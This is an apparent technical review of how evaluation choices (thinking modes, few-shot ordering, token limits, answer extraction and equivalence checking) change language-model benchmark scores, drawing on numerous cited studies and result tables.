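Many current models have a thinking mode. Switching it off does not guarantee direct answers, because the model can still reason in its visible reply. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with thinking off, or at its minimum for Gemini 3 Flash, which has no off setting. They also tried strictly requesting only the answer and, on the four models that allowed it, starting the reply for the model with "The answer is" and an open answer box.

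| Question type | Replies with reasoning, thinking off | The same, with a strict request | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, strict request | Accuracy, answer begun for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% | 84% | 84% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 78% | 73% | 60% |
| Open | 99.7% | 62% | 84% | 72% | 33% |

*The reasoning columns cover all the models, the accuracy columns only the four whose replies could be started for them.*

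The open questions came from GSM8K and MATH, where suppressing the reasoning reduced accuracy the most. The loss shown in the last column is probably a little too large, because only the first boxed answer counted, even if the model corrected itself afterwards.

The three question types came from different benchmarks, so Lei and colleagues also rewrote one set of numerical questions in all three forms for Qwen3-32B. With thinking off, the model reasoned in 37% of its replies when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87% when it had to choose from options, and 90% when the question was open. Answer format therefore also affects how often a model reasons, so "no thinking" scores on multiple-choice and open questions are hard to compare.

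Ariel and colleagues note that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning turned off. An evaluator who can't write the start of these models' replies can get a direct answer only by asking for one.

### Worked examples and their order

Evaluators often put a few solved problems before the real one. If these examples show only answers, they can stop the model from reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues placed five GSM8K questions with bare answers before the request, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline, where they had removed useful working. They raised it by 2.9 points in the forced baseline, which already had no working.

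The order of the examples can matter as well. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five orders and tested each order on the same 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Order of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (as in the source) | 35.8% |
| 4, 3, 2, 5, 1 | 48.0% |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 51.0% |
| 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 68.9% |
| 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 69.8% |

With 1,000 questions, sampling error is about 3 points either way, too small to explain a 34-point range. But these are five of 120 possible orders, for one model, one set of examples and one prompt, so they can't establish how large the effect usually is, as Verma acknowledges. The scores also don't distinguish wrong answers from unreadable ones. The lowest, 35.8%, is so close to the 25% expected from guessing that badly formatted replies seem at least as likely a cause as lost knowledge.

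Adding more examples doesn't necessarily make scores less sensitive to their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested the same examples, with their reasoning written out, in five random orders. On reasoning tasks, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of examples grew, while on other tasks it varied little. To separate the effect of order from the effect of which examples are chosen, evaluators can follow *Order Matters* (2025), which puts every set of examples in alphabetical order by default and then changes either the set or the order, but not both.

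### What happens when the limit is too low

Every evaluation limits the number of tokens in a reply. Truncation occurs when a reply reaches this limit and the software stops the model, often before it has given an answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the whole GSM8K test set with thinking off and changed only the limit.

| Limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Replies that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
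| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

A score of 51.55% would look plausible for a small model, and only the last column shows that the 256-token limit cut off most of the replies. Since only 40.8% of replies finished, some of those cut off must still have counted as correct, presumably because they had stated their answer and carried on writing.

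In a second sweep, Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Seven final answers changed, none of them from wrong to right. The higher limit barely lengthened the replies, which averaged 293 tokens instead of 290.

Thinking modes need a much higher token limit. With thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all 256 on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Verma accidentally created the same problem in the first run of the JSON experiment. Thinking was on in the free-text condition, and the replies ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. The model scored 27.2% in that condition, which looked like a large effect of the format.

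Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, compared Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off under the same limits, also on GSM8K. At 512 tokens it scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with it on. They split the second figure into finished and unfinished replies:

accuracy = *F*·*a* + (1 − *F*)·*b*

Overall accuracy is *F* × *a* + (1 − *F*) × *b*, where *F* is the share of replies that finished, *a* is the accuracy of those replies and *b* is the accuracy of the rest. Only 37.4% of replies finished, and 99.0% of those were right. For the unfinished replies, a program took whatever number it could find as the answer, and 31.8% were right. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the thinking mode caught up.

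A low limit can also make a stronger model look weaker. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% at 512 tokens, because it reasoned at greater length and finished 0.7% of its replies. Even at 4,096 tokens it scored 87.5%, against 98.0% with thinking off. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B did better on programming olympiad problems at short lengths, but the gpt-oss models overtook them at higher limits.

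Evaluators now set much higher limits, but models also write much more. Ariel and colleagues allowed 30,720 tokens when they tested eight models with thinking on. Qwen3.5-35B hit that limit on 42% of GSM8K problems and scored 55.3%, compared with 96.3% when it reasoned in its visible reply with thinking off. The team always took the model's most probable next token, which can trap a model in repetition and may have made it hit the limit more often. On coding problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.2 points higher when *GVS5H* (2026) raised its limit from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens.

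### Counting the unfinished replies

Evaluators can count replies cut off by the length limit as wrong or leave them out, as with other replies that have no readable answer, and this choice can change the score a lot. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary addition problems of increasing size. Between 3% and 25% of its replies hit the limit, depending on the input format. Leaving them out would have raised its accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some problem sizes.

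Leaving out unfinished answers also biases the score, because the problems a model finishes tend to be easier. In the GSM8K test by Nie and colleagues, it would raise the thinking mode's score from 56.9% to 99.0%, although its accuracy with enough tokens was about 93%. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) therefore reports three scores: one on all problems, one on those the model finished, and one on those every model finished. The third compares models on the same problems, but there may be few of them. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B still hit the limit on 59.7% of the GPQA questions and LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5%, so the shared set would contain at most about 40% of the questions.

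*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the share of unfinished replies by the difference in pass rate between finished and unfinished ones. The product is exactly how much the overall pass rate changes when unfinished replies are left out. It is a reasonable upper bound on how much the length limit lowers the score, provided the unfinished problems are no easier than the rest. For example, if 2% of replies hit the limit and their pass rate is 60 points lower, the limit has lowered the score by at most 1.2 points.

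### Choosing a limit

Asking the model to be brief is not a substitute for setting a limit. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to think for 256 tokens, it used 433 on average, and when asked for 1,024, it used 735, with little change in accuracy.

Verma recommends choosing the limit on a separate set of problems. The evaluator raises the limit until almost no replies reach it and the score is within a preset tolerance of its plateau, then confirms the choice on a second set. *DiffAdapt* (2025) uses a simpler method, running each model once with a generous limit and setting the final limit near the length of the longest reply. For Qwen3-4B, this gave limits of 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME problems. Some margin above the longest reply is sensible because a new run can produce a longer one. The limit needs rechecking whenever the model, prompt, benchmark or thinking mode changes.

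Raising the token limit doesn't always prevent unfinished answers. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used up to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call and reached its 64,000-token limit before finishing the answer. When the limit was raised, the reasoning expanded to fill it, so the experiment used medium effort for that model.

Another remedy is to reserve separate tokens for the answer. Nie and colleagues passed unfinished reasoning to a second call with thinking off, which only had to produce an answer. On MATH-500, with a 4,096-token limit on reasoning, this raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.0%, partly because a first attempt without thinking had already answered the easier problems. However, unfinished reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Broken Chains* (2026), Gemini solved 67% of AIME problems with no reasoning and 17%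 with reasoning that the limit had cut short.

Verma asks evaluators to publish four things with every score:

- the limit itself;
- the actual lengths of the replies, preferably the median and the high percentiles;
- the share of replies that reached the limit;
- the conditions, such as a stop phrase, under which the software ends a reply.

For models with a thinking mode, researchers should report the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately where possible. If they claim a gain from reasoning, they should also give the exact wording of the prompt that asks for a direct answer. Ariel and colleagues propose also reporting what share of each model's replies to that prompt are long.

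## Finding the final answer in a chain of thought

Besides the final answer, a chain of thought may contain intermediate results, answers the model rejected, and numbers from a check at the end. Extractors differ in how they separate the final answer from the rest.

### Markers, last numbers and loose patterns

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils, 6 of the pencils are broken, and the question is how many it can sell. A model's reply begins with these two lines:

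> Twelve boxes of 8 pencils hold 12 × 8 = 96
>
> Six are broken, which leaves 90.

The table shows three ways the reply might end and what three simple rules would extract from each. The loose pattern looks first for "answer is" or "final answer", then for an equals sign and a number at the end of a line. If it finds neither, it takes the last number.

| End of the reply | Number after the hash signs | Last number | Loose pattern |
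|---|---|---|---|
| `#### 90` | 90 | 90 | 96 |
| `So the shop can sell 90 pencils.` | none | 90 | 96 |
| `#### 90`, then `Check: 90 and 6 make 96.` | 90 | 96 | 96 |

*Invented example. The correct answer is 90.*

The loose pattern would work for a reply that ends with "total = 90", but here it matches the multiplication in the first line. The last-number rule fails when the model checks its work after giving the answer, and the marker rule fails when the model omits the marker.

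Verma applied three rules of this kind to one saved set of Qwen3-8B replies, which covered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Loose pattern | 720 | 54.59% |

The loose pattern had picked up intermediate arithmetic in some replies. Scoring by the last number gave 33 more correct answers than scoring by the marker, because some replies carried on after the marker or gave their final value later. The last-number rule might do worse with another model that adds more checks and remarks after its answer. It may also have missed some correct answers here, since the same model scored 92.04% at the same 512-token limit in Verma's test of length limits, although the prompts may have differed.

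Different extraction rules rarely produce large gaps in scores. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. One benchmark reports three scores for the same replies without saying which is official. Among the eight models affected by the choice of extraction rule, the median gap was 1.3 points, but one model scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to.

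A missing marker lowers some models' scores more than others'. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 open models to end their replies with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They compared rule-based scores with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On open-ended mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B's rule-based score was 30.4 points too low, and replies the rules could not parse accounted for 29.0 of those points. Such replies lowered Llama 3 8B's score by only 0.8 points.

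A model can give many unreadable replies and still lose few points. About a fifth of Qwen3-32B's mathematics replies were unreadable, but this lowered its score by only 2.6 points, presumably because most of those replies were wrong or unfinished anyway.

Many evaluators add a fallback for replies without the marker. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about systems that change step by step, looks for "Final Answer:" first. If the phrase is missing, it takes the last whole number or true/false value in the reply, and if there is none, it counts the reply as wrong. This recovers answers in an unexpected format, but it can also assign an arbitrary answer to a reply that gave none.

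The rule also has to match the instructions in the prompt. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the last line of the reply should contain a code describing the severity of a software flaw, according to the prompt's instructions, but the official program takes the last such code anywhere in the reply. Reading only the last line gave a different result from the official program in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of the two methods found a code.

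### Searching for a letter in prose

Option letters are harder to find than numbers, partly because "A" and "I" are also English words. According to *ABCD* (2026), the code for MMLU-Pro first searches for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If its earlier searches fail, it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. It would then extract option I from a reply that ends "That is as far as I can get".

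*ABCD* found that its version of the first pattern worked for over 95% of replies from most models, but for only 70% to 80% of replies from two DeepSeek models. Errors in the fallback would therefore affect those two models most. If every rule fails, *ABCD* picks an answer at random, so a reply with no answer can still be marked correct.

Adding patterns can create new mistakes. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* tries five patterns and, if none matches, takes any letter that follows "answer" or "correct". From "The correct option is C", it would take the "o" of "option". A language model also reads each reply, and its answer takes precedence, so these mistakes may rarely affect the score.

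In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) used five rules to extract final answers from five reasoning models' replies on MMLU. The choice of rule changed the ranking. From best to worst, the three Qwen3 models ranked 8B, 32B, 14B with the strictest rule and 14B, 32B, 8B with a broader set of phrases. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with the strictest rule and 72.1% with the rule that the evaluation software supplies for that benchmark.

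They also point out that when a question asks which statement is *not* correct, the model may write "B is correct" while ruling out option B, and a pattern that looks for those words would extract B as the answer.

### The collapse on ARC-Challenge

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, describe an extraction failure in their own software. They gave five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test with four options per question. Four of their prompts led the models to answer immediately with a letter. A fifth asked them to think step by step and give the letter on the last line. The software marked a reply correct if the reply, or its last non-empty line, began with the correct letter.

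| Model | Direct prompts (mean of four) | Reasoning prompt, original rule | Same replies, phrase patterns | Same replies, letter added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

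Karmakar and Chatterjee changed the prompt to ask for reasoning but kept the grading rule that had worked for direct prompts. The models tended to end with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C", and the rule failed because that sentence begins with a T rather than the answer letter. As a result, every model appeared to score below the 25% expected from guessing.

They tried two repairs on the saved replies. The first searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second added a line to each reply to introduce the final answer, then let the model write only A, B, C or D. With the second repair, accuracy averaged 80.8%, close to the 79.6% for the direct prompts, so the reasoning had made little difference on average.

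Another rule in the same software gave scores of 47.2% to 71.2% for these replies. It takes the first character of the reply if that is an option letter, and otherwise searches upwards from the last line for a letter on its own. Applied literally, it would extract B from a reply that starts with "Based on the question", which may be one reason it did worse than the phrase patterns.

The two repairs differed most for Qwen-2.5-7B. Some of its replies became repetitive before the 256-token limit cut them off, which made the phrase patterns unreliable. The model could still give a letter when forced to, but that letter may not have been in the original reply.

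### Reading the letter probabilities

For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can find the answer without searching the model's text. The evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:", compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option letter as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the answer.

The same label can correspond to several tokens, for example with and without a leading space. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry for judging statements about images, adds up the probabilities of variants such as "True", "true" and "TRUE" before comparing the total with that for "False". This method gives every question an answer and also shows how much more probability the model assigns to that answer than to the alternative.

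The method assumes that the model is about to write an answer letter. Suppose the model would instead begin "The correct answer is C". It might assign a probability of 97% to "The", 2% to "A", which often begins a sentence, and 0.5% to "C". The software compares only the answer letters, so it picks A.

Verma found this kind of mismatch when testing Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four set-ups. In the table, "chat format" means the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

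| Prompt | How the answer was found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format, no examples | Letter extracted from the reply | 77.2% |
| Plain text, five examples | Letter probabilities | 75.8% |
| Chat format, five examples | Letter extracted from the reply | 75.2% |
| Chat format | Letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

The differences among the first three scores could be due to chance. The fourth score is below the 25% expected from guessing because the software looked for the answer letter in a place where it did not reliably appear in the chat format. Verma also compared generated answers with letter probabilities on other models in the chat format. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, and Verma did not establish why it varied so much.

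Letter probabilities can also give the higher score. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B scored 86.6% using letter probabilities and 45.7% when a pattern extracted the letter from its reply. Qwen3.6-35B had the opposite result, scoring 59.2% using probabilities and 85.9% using generated answers. The median gap among the eight affected models was 2.8 points.

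Some versions score each option separately and never show the model the full list. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, reports notably lower scores with this method than with generated answers. It attributes the difference to the model being unable to rule options out by comparing them.

Letter probabilities read straight after the question show how a model answers without reasoning, which is their main drawback for a reasoning benchmark. Jo and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 53.0% on MMLU this way and 64.8% when it reasoned first and they extracted its answer with the best rule. To use letter probabilities on a reasoning model, an evaluator has to let it finish reasoning, then add "Answer:" and read the probabilities there.

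### Comparing extractors with human readers

Trained language models can also extract answers. *xFinder* (2024) introduced a family of small models for this task. The smallest, with 500 million parameters, extracted answers correctly 93.42% of the time, compared with 74.38% for the rules in the best evaluation software tested.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared two xFinder models with letter probabilities and a set of 18 phrase patterns. They collected replies from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions. Four people read a sample of 1,000 replies and recorded the option each reply chose, or that it had no valid answer. All four read the same 200 replies so that the researchers could measure agreement among the readers.

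The table gives Cohen's kappa, which, like Scott's π, corrects for agreement by chance. Here 100 is perfect agreement.

| Method | No instructions on format | Reasoning requested | Format requested | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | n/a | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder-Llama (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
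| xFinder-Qwen (500 million parameters) | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the prompt requested a format, the phrase patterns did almost as well as the trained models. Molfese and colleagues had tuned those patterns on a sample of the replies, which may be why xFinder's advantage was smaller than in the original tests. When the prompt asked for reasoning, every automatic method agreed less with people. People still agreed closely with one another, so most replies contained an identifiable answer, but the extractors were worse at finding it.

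When xFinder extracted the answers, the format request lowered the models' scores by 1.7 points on average, and by 2.5 points on science and mathematics questions. It made little difference on humanities questions. Because the extractors are less accurate on free-form replies, the true gain from letting models reason freely may be larger.

Molfese and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between easy extraction and good reasoning. That may be too strong, since none of their four prompts asked for both reasoning and a fixed final line. The experiments on JSON and other structures showed that letting a model reason first and format its answer afterwards recovers most of the lost accuracy.

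### Mistakes of model extractors

The xFinder models' labels differed from the human readers' mostly on replies that the readers had marked as having no valid answer. In one, the tested model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". In another, it called each of four statements about a function the correct answer.

Molfese and colleagues tested this more systematically by using Gemini 1.5 Flash to create 1,000 replies whose final answer contradicted the reasoning and 1,000 that argued for several answers. xFinder-Llama recognised 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as invalid. xFinder-Qwen recognised less than 1% of each.

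On a benchmark that grades only the final answer, a grader can reasonably read "Answer: B. Africa" as B, but choosing one answer for a model that gave four is harder to justify.

A model used to extract answers can also solve the problem itself, which gives the tested model credit for the extractor's knowledge. Molfese and colleagues gave the xFinder models deliberately ambiguous replies to ARC-Challenge questions. For one type of reply, xFinder-Llama chose an option in 67.6% of cases, and 82.3% of those options were correct, far more than the 25% expected from guessing.

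MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, part of the documentation for a benchmark of measurements on medical images, describes several safeguards against this. The extractor isn't given the image or the reference answer. It has to quote the sentence that contains the answer, and a program then finds that sentence in the reply and reads the numbers from it. The extractor can add answers the original rule missed but can't change those the rule found.

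The original rule accepted only answers between two particular tags. On tumour and lesion measurements, using a model to extract answers instead raised the share of readable replies from 77.0% to 89.7% across 18 models, and from 14.5% to 97.9% for Llama-3.2-11B. These figures don't measure how many answers were right.

Even a good extractor needs testing on each task. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used Qwen3-30B to copy answers into JSON and had people check the results. Qwen3-30B extracted the answer correctly 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, and was slightly less accurate on replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

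### Asking the model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues propose a method called Answer Regeneration. After the model has finished reasoning, the software gives it the question and its own output, switches off its thinking mode and adds "Answer:". For multiple-choice questions, the software then reads the model's probabilities for the answer letters. For other questions, it extracts the answer from the short text the model writes next.

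On MMLU, restating gave higher scores than the best extraction rule for each model. Some of the gain may come from replies whose reasoning was unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. For Qwen3-32B, 2.8% of replies were unfinished, and the best rule failed to get a correct answer from 62.9% of those, so restating them could have added at most 0.028 × 62.9, or 1.8 points. The last column gives this maximum for each model.

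| Model | Best extraction rule | Restated answer | Gain (points) | Most that unfinished replies could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 | 5.1 |

At least 3.2 points of Qwen3-32B's gain must have come from finished replies whose answers the rules had misread or missed. For the other four models, unfinished replies could account for the whole gain. Jo and colleagues see the method's ability to produce an answer when the reasoning contains none as an advantage. But that answer comes from the second call, so the evaluator has to decide whether to give credit for it.

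They also note that the restated answers rank the three Qwen3 models by size. This is weak support, because it assumes that the larger model is better. Their manual check of 300 replies where restating and extraction gave different answers is more convincing, because the restated answer matched the human reading far more often. Restating also did well on GSM8K, though for Qwen3-8B it scored 91.1%, slightly below the best rule's 91.9%.

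Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, tested whether a model that restates its answer may be solving the problem again. They collected reasoning from three models, gave it back to the model that wrote it, and asked for the answer in two ways. In one, the model could write freely. In the other, it had to complete a phrase beginning "Thus, the answer is". They also ran both versions with no reasoning supplied. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, with each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems run ten times:

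| Benchmark | Reasoning supplied | Model writes freely | Model completes the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Yes | 88.00% | 88.67% |
| AIME 2025 | No | 46.33% | 0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 78.28% | 78.79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | No | 67.17% | 46.97% |

With its full reasoning available, DeepSeek did about equally well whether or not it was free to write a long reply. Without that reasoning, it could still solve nearly half of the AIME problems if it was free to write one. An evaluator who asks the model to restate its answer and allows a long reply may therefore be scoring a second attempt at the problem.

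Answer Regeneration adds "Answer:" and switches off thinking, so it is closer to the phrase completion. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, this should largely prevent the model from solving the problem again. It offers less protection on multiple-choice questions, because models can often pick the right option without reasoning. DeepSeek got 46.97% on GPQA-Diamond with no reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU, which is easier still, Qwen3-32B scores 78.4% from letter probabilities alone.

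But Jo and colleagues also had much smaller models read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and give the final answer, and the results suggest that most of Qwen3-32B's gain is real. The score was 86.3% when Qwen3-0.6B gave the answer, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B did. A model as small as Qwen3-0.6B is unlikely to have produced the answers on its own, so it must have taken most of them from the larger model's reasoning.

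Using a stronger model to restate the answers can raise the score more. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them. Qwen3-8B may have read the reasoning better or corrected some of the answers. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both steps, which at least keeps another model's knowledge out of the score.

Even completing a phrase can involve some reasoning. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's AIME reasoning, the model still completed the phrase correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the unmasked text. It could apparently work out the last step from the remaining numbers.

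The method also works well when the reasoning contains misleading answers. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into the reasoning three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. A phrase pattern could easily have extracted 123. But if a model reasons correctly and then states the wrong answer, restating may replace that answer with the one its reasoning supports, and the model would get credit for an answer it did not give.

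### Checking how often extraction fails

The share of replies with no readable answer is a useful first check, especially when two conditions produce replies of different lengths. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) compared ordinary replies with compressed ones, and some models seemed to do better on science and mathematics questions when they wrote less. But the extractor found an answer in only 49.2% of Gemma-4-E4B's ordinary replies, and the rate was 38.7 percentage points higher for its compressed replies. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from extracting more answers. *CAVEWOMAN* reports no gains when fewer than 95% of the ordinary replies were readable.

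This check can't detect when an extractor takes the wrong number, so Verma recommends testing the extractor on replies that people have labelled, including some with intermediate results, several boxed answers, units and broken formatting. If an evaluator tries several extraction methods in turn, recording which one supplied each answer also helps. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of models' environmental decisions, labels each result with the method that produced it. It lets the model finish reasoning, extracts the choice with a second call that enforces a schema, and asks a follow-up question if that fails.

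Berriche and colleagues report an extreme example of what can happen without such checks. On a task of identifying the type of weakness behind a software flaw, the benchmark's program could read only 2 of Gemma-4-31B's 1,000 replies. Both were correct, and the program left out the rest, so the model scored 100%. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong would have given it 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with consistent settings and used a language model to extract and judge the answers, Gemma-4-31B scored 70.9%.

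## Checking by rule whether two answers are equal

After the extractor finds the model's final answer, a checker compares it with the reference answer. In mathematics, these checkers rarely accept wrong answers but reject a fair number of correct ones.

### From matching strings to comparing expressions

A checker usually tries the cheapest comparison first and continues only if that fails. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) uses this sequence for MATH:

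1. Clean both answers. The program puts fractions and roots in a standard form and removes units, degree signs, currency symbols and the separators in large numbers. If the two strings now match, the answer passes.
2. Parse them. The program tries to read each string, which is often LaTeX, as a number or an algebraic expression.
3. Compare the numbers. If both answers are numbers, the answer passes when they agree to within 0.000001.
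4. Compare the expressions. As a last resort, the program subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result. The answer passes if nothing is left.

The last step accepts n(n+1)/2 as equal to n²/2 + n/2 because their difference simplifies to zero. It is limited to five seconds because models can write expressions that take an extremely long time to simplify.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) substitutes sample values for the variables in two formulas and compares the results, which is quicker than simplifying them. However, two formulas can agree at every sampled value and still differ elsewhere.

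A checker that lacks one of these steps, or does it badly, can reject a correct answer:

| Correct answer | Reference answer | How a checker can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| `0.5` | `\frac{1}{2}` | It compares strings but not values |
| `\frac{2}{4}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | It compares strings but not values |
| `\frac{1}{2}.` | `\frac{1}{2}` | Cleaning leaves the full stop, and the parser fails |
| `10` | `10 cm` | Cleaning leaves the unit |
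| `{2, 1}` | `{1, 2}` | It has no rule for sets, which it can't subtract like numbers |

*Invented examples.*

The case in the first row still occurs in current research. Gulati and Wunder (2026) clean MATH answers in *Auditing the Judge* and compare them as strings, comparing them numerically only when both are plain numbers. Their checker treats `\dfrac{1}{2}` and `\frac{1}{2}` as the same answer but rejects 0.5 as a match, and they acknowledge that it may mislabel equivalent forms.

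Sets and matrices need their own rules. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* compares finite sets element by element and intervals by their endpoints. It also treats "x = 1" as 1.

Algebra software can also fail to match equal answers that are written slightly differently. In one example from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), SymPy, the algebra library behind many of these checkers, failed to match `-4in` with `-4n\mathrm{i}`, which differs only in the order of the factors and the typeface of the imaginary unit. In another, it failed because the model had used a different letter for the index of a general formula.

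More cleaning can cause grading errors. If the reference answer is 3 hours, a checker that deletes units will reject 180 minutes and accept 3 minutes.

### Errors and disputed conventions

Rejecting 0.5 when the key is 1/2 is an error unless the question asked for a fraction, because the two are exactly equal. But 85.71 only approximates 600/7, so whether it should count depends on how much precision the question required. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 85.71 among the correct answers that checkers wrongly reject, along with 1.3% where the key is 1.27%, which many examiners would mark wrong.

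Similarly, if the reference answer is 1/2, an answer of 2/4 has the right value but is wrong if the problem asked for lowest terms. A checker that is given only the two answers can't determine whether the problem asked for lowest terms.

Evaluators can settle such cases by writing the conventions down. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) accepts equivalent fractions and reordered sets, but accepts an approximation only if the question or the reference answer permits one. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) specifies that 1/2 equals 0.5 and that order matters only in ordered lists such as vectors. Both sets of rules are for a model judge, but anyone writing a rule-based checker has to settle the same questions.

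Math-Verify converts 10% to 0.1, a sensible convention that works when the answer key is 0.1. But if the question asks "what percentage" and the key is 10, a checker that tries only this conversion will reject the correct answer 10%. Lee and colleagues saw a program reject such an answer.

A checker may be designed to reject answers that a study thinks it should accept. If the key is the interval (−∞, −5) and a checker rejects "k < −5", Xu and colleagues count that as a false rejection. Math-Verify rejects such answers on purpose because, as Hugging Face explains, a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise get credit for repeating it. Math-Verify does accept an interval when the key is an inequality, and an evaluator can change a setting to allow matches in both directions.

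### Testing a checker with rewritten answers

To find a checker's mistakes, someone normally has to decide which answers are correct. Xin avoids this by rewriting the reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop. The rewritten answer must be correct, so any rejection is an error. Changing the meaning, for instance by adding 1 to a number, tests whether the checker accepts wrong answers.

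The audit started from 4,990 reference answers. Most came from GSM8K, MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math, but Xin generated 2,000, partly because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in those sources. Applying 43 kinds of rewrite and running four checkers on the results gave 307,420 verdicts.

Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, one that reads LaTeX and one that reads plain expressions such as 1/2. The third, from the DeepSeekMath project, cleans the answers and compares them as strings. The fourth was a cascade that compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then as SymPy expressions.

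| Checker | Accepted, rewrites it supports | Returned a verdict on those | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath string comparison | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% |

*Rewrites that keep the meaning. In the last column, 87.0% and 41.7% follow from Xin's counts. The cascade and the LaTeX configuration support every rewrite, so their figures don't change.*

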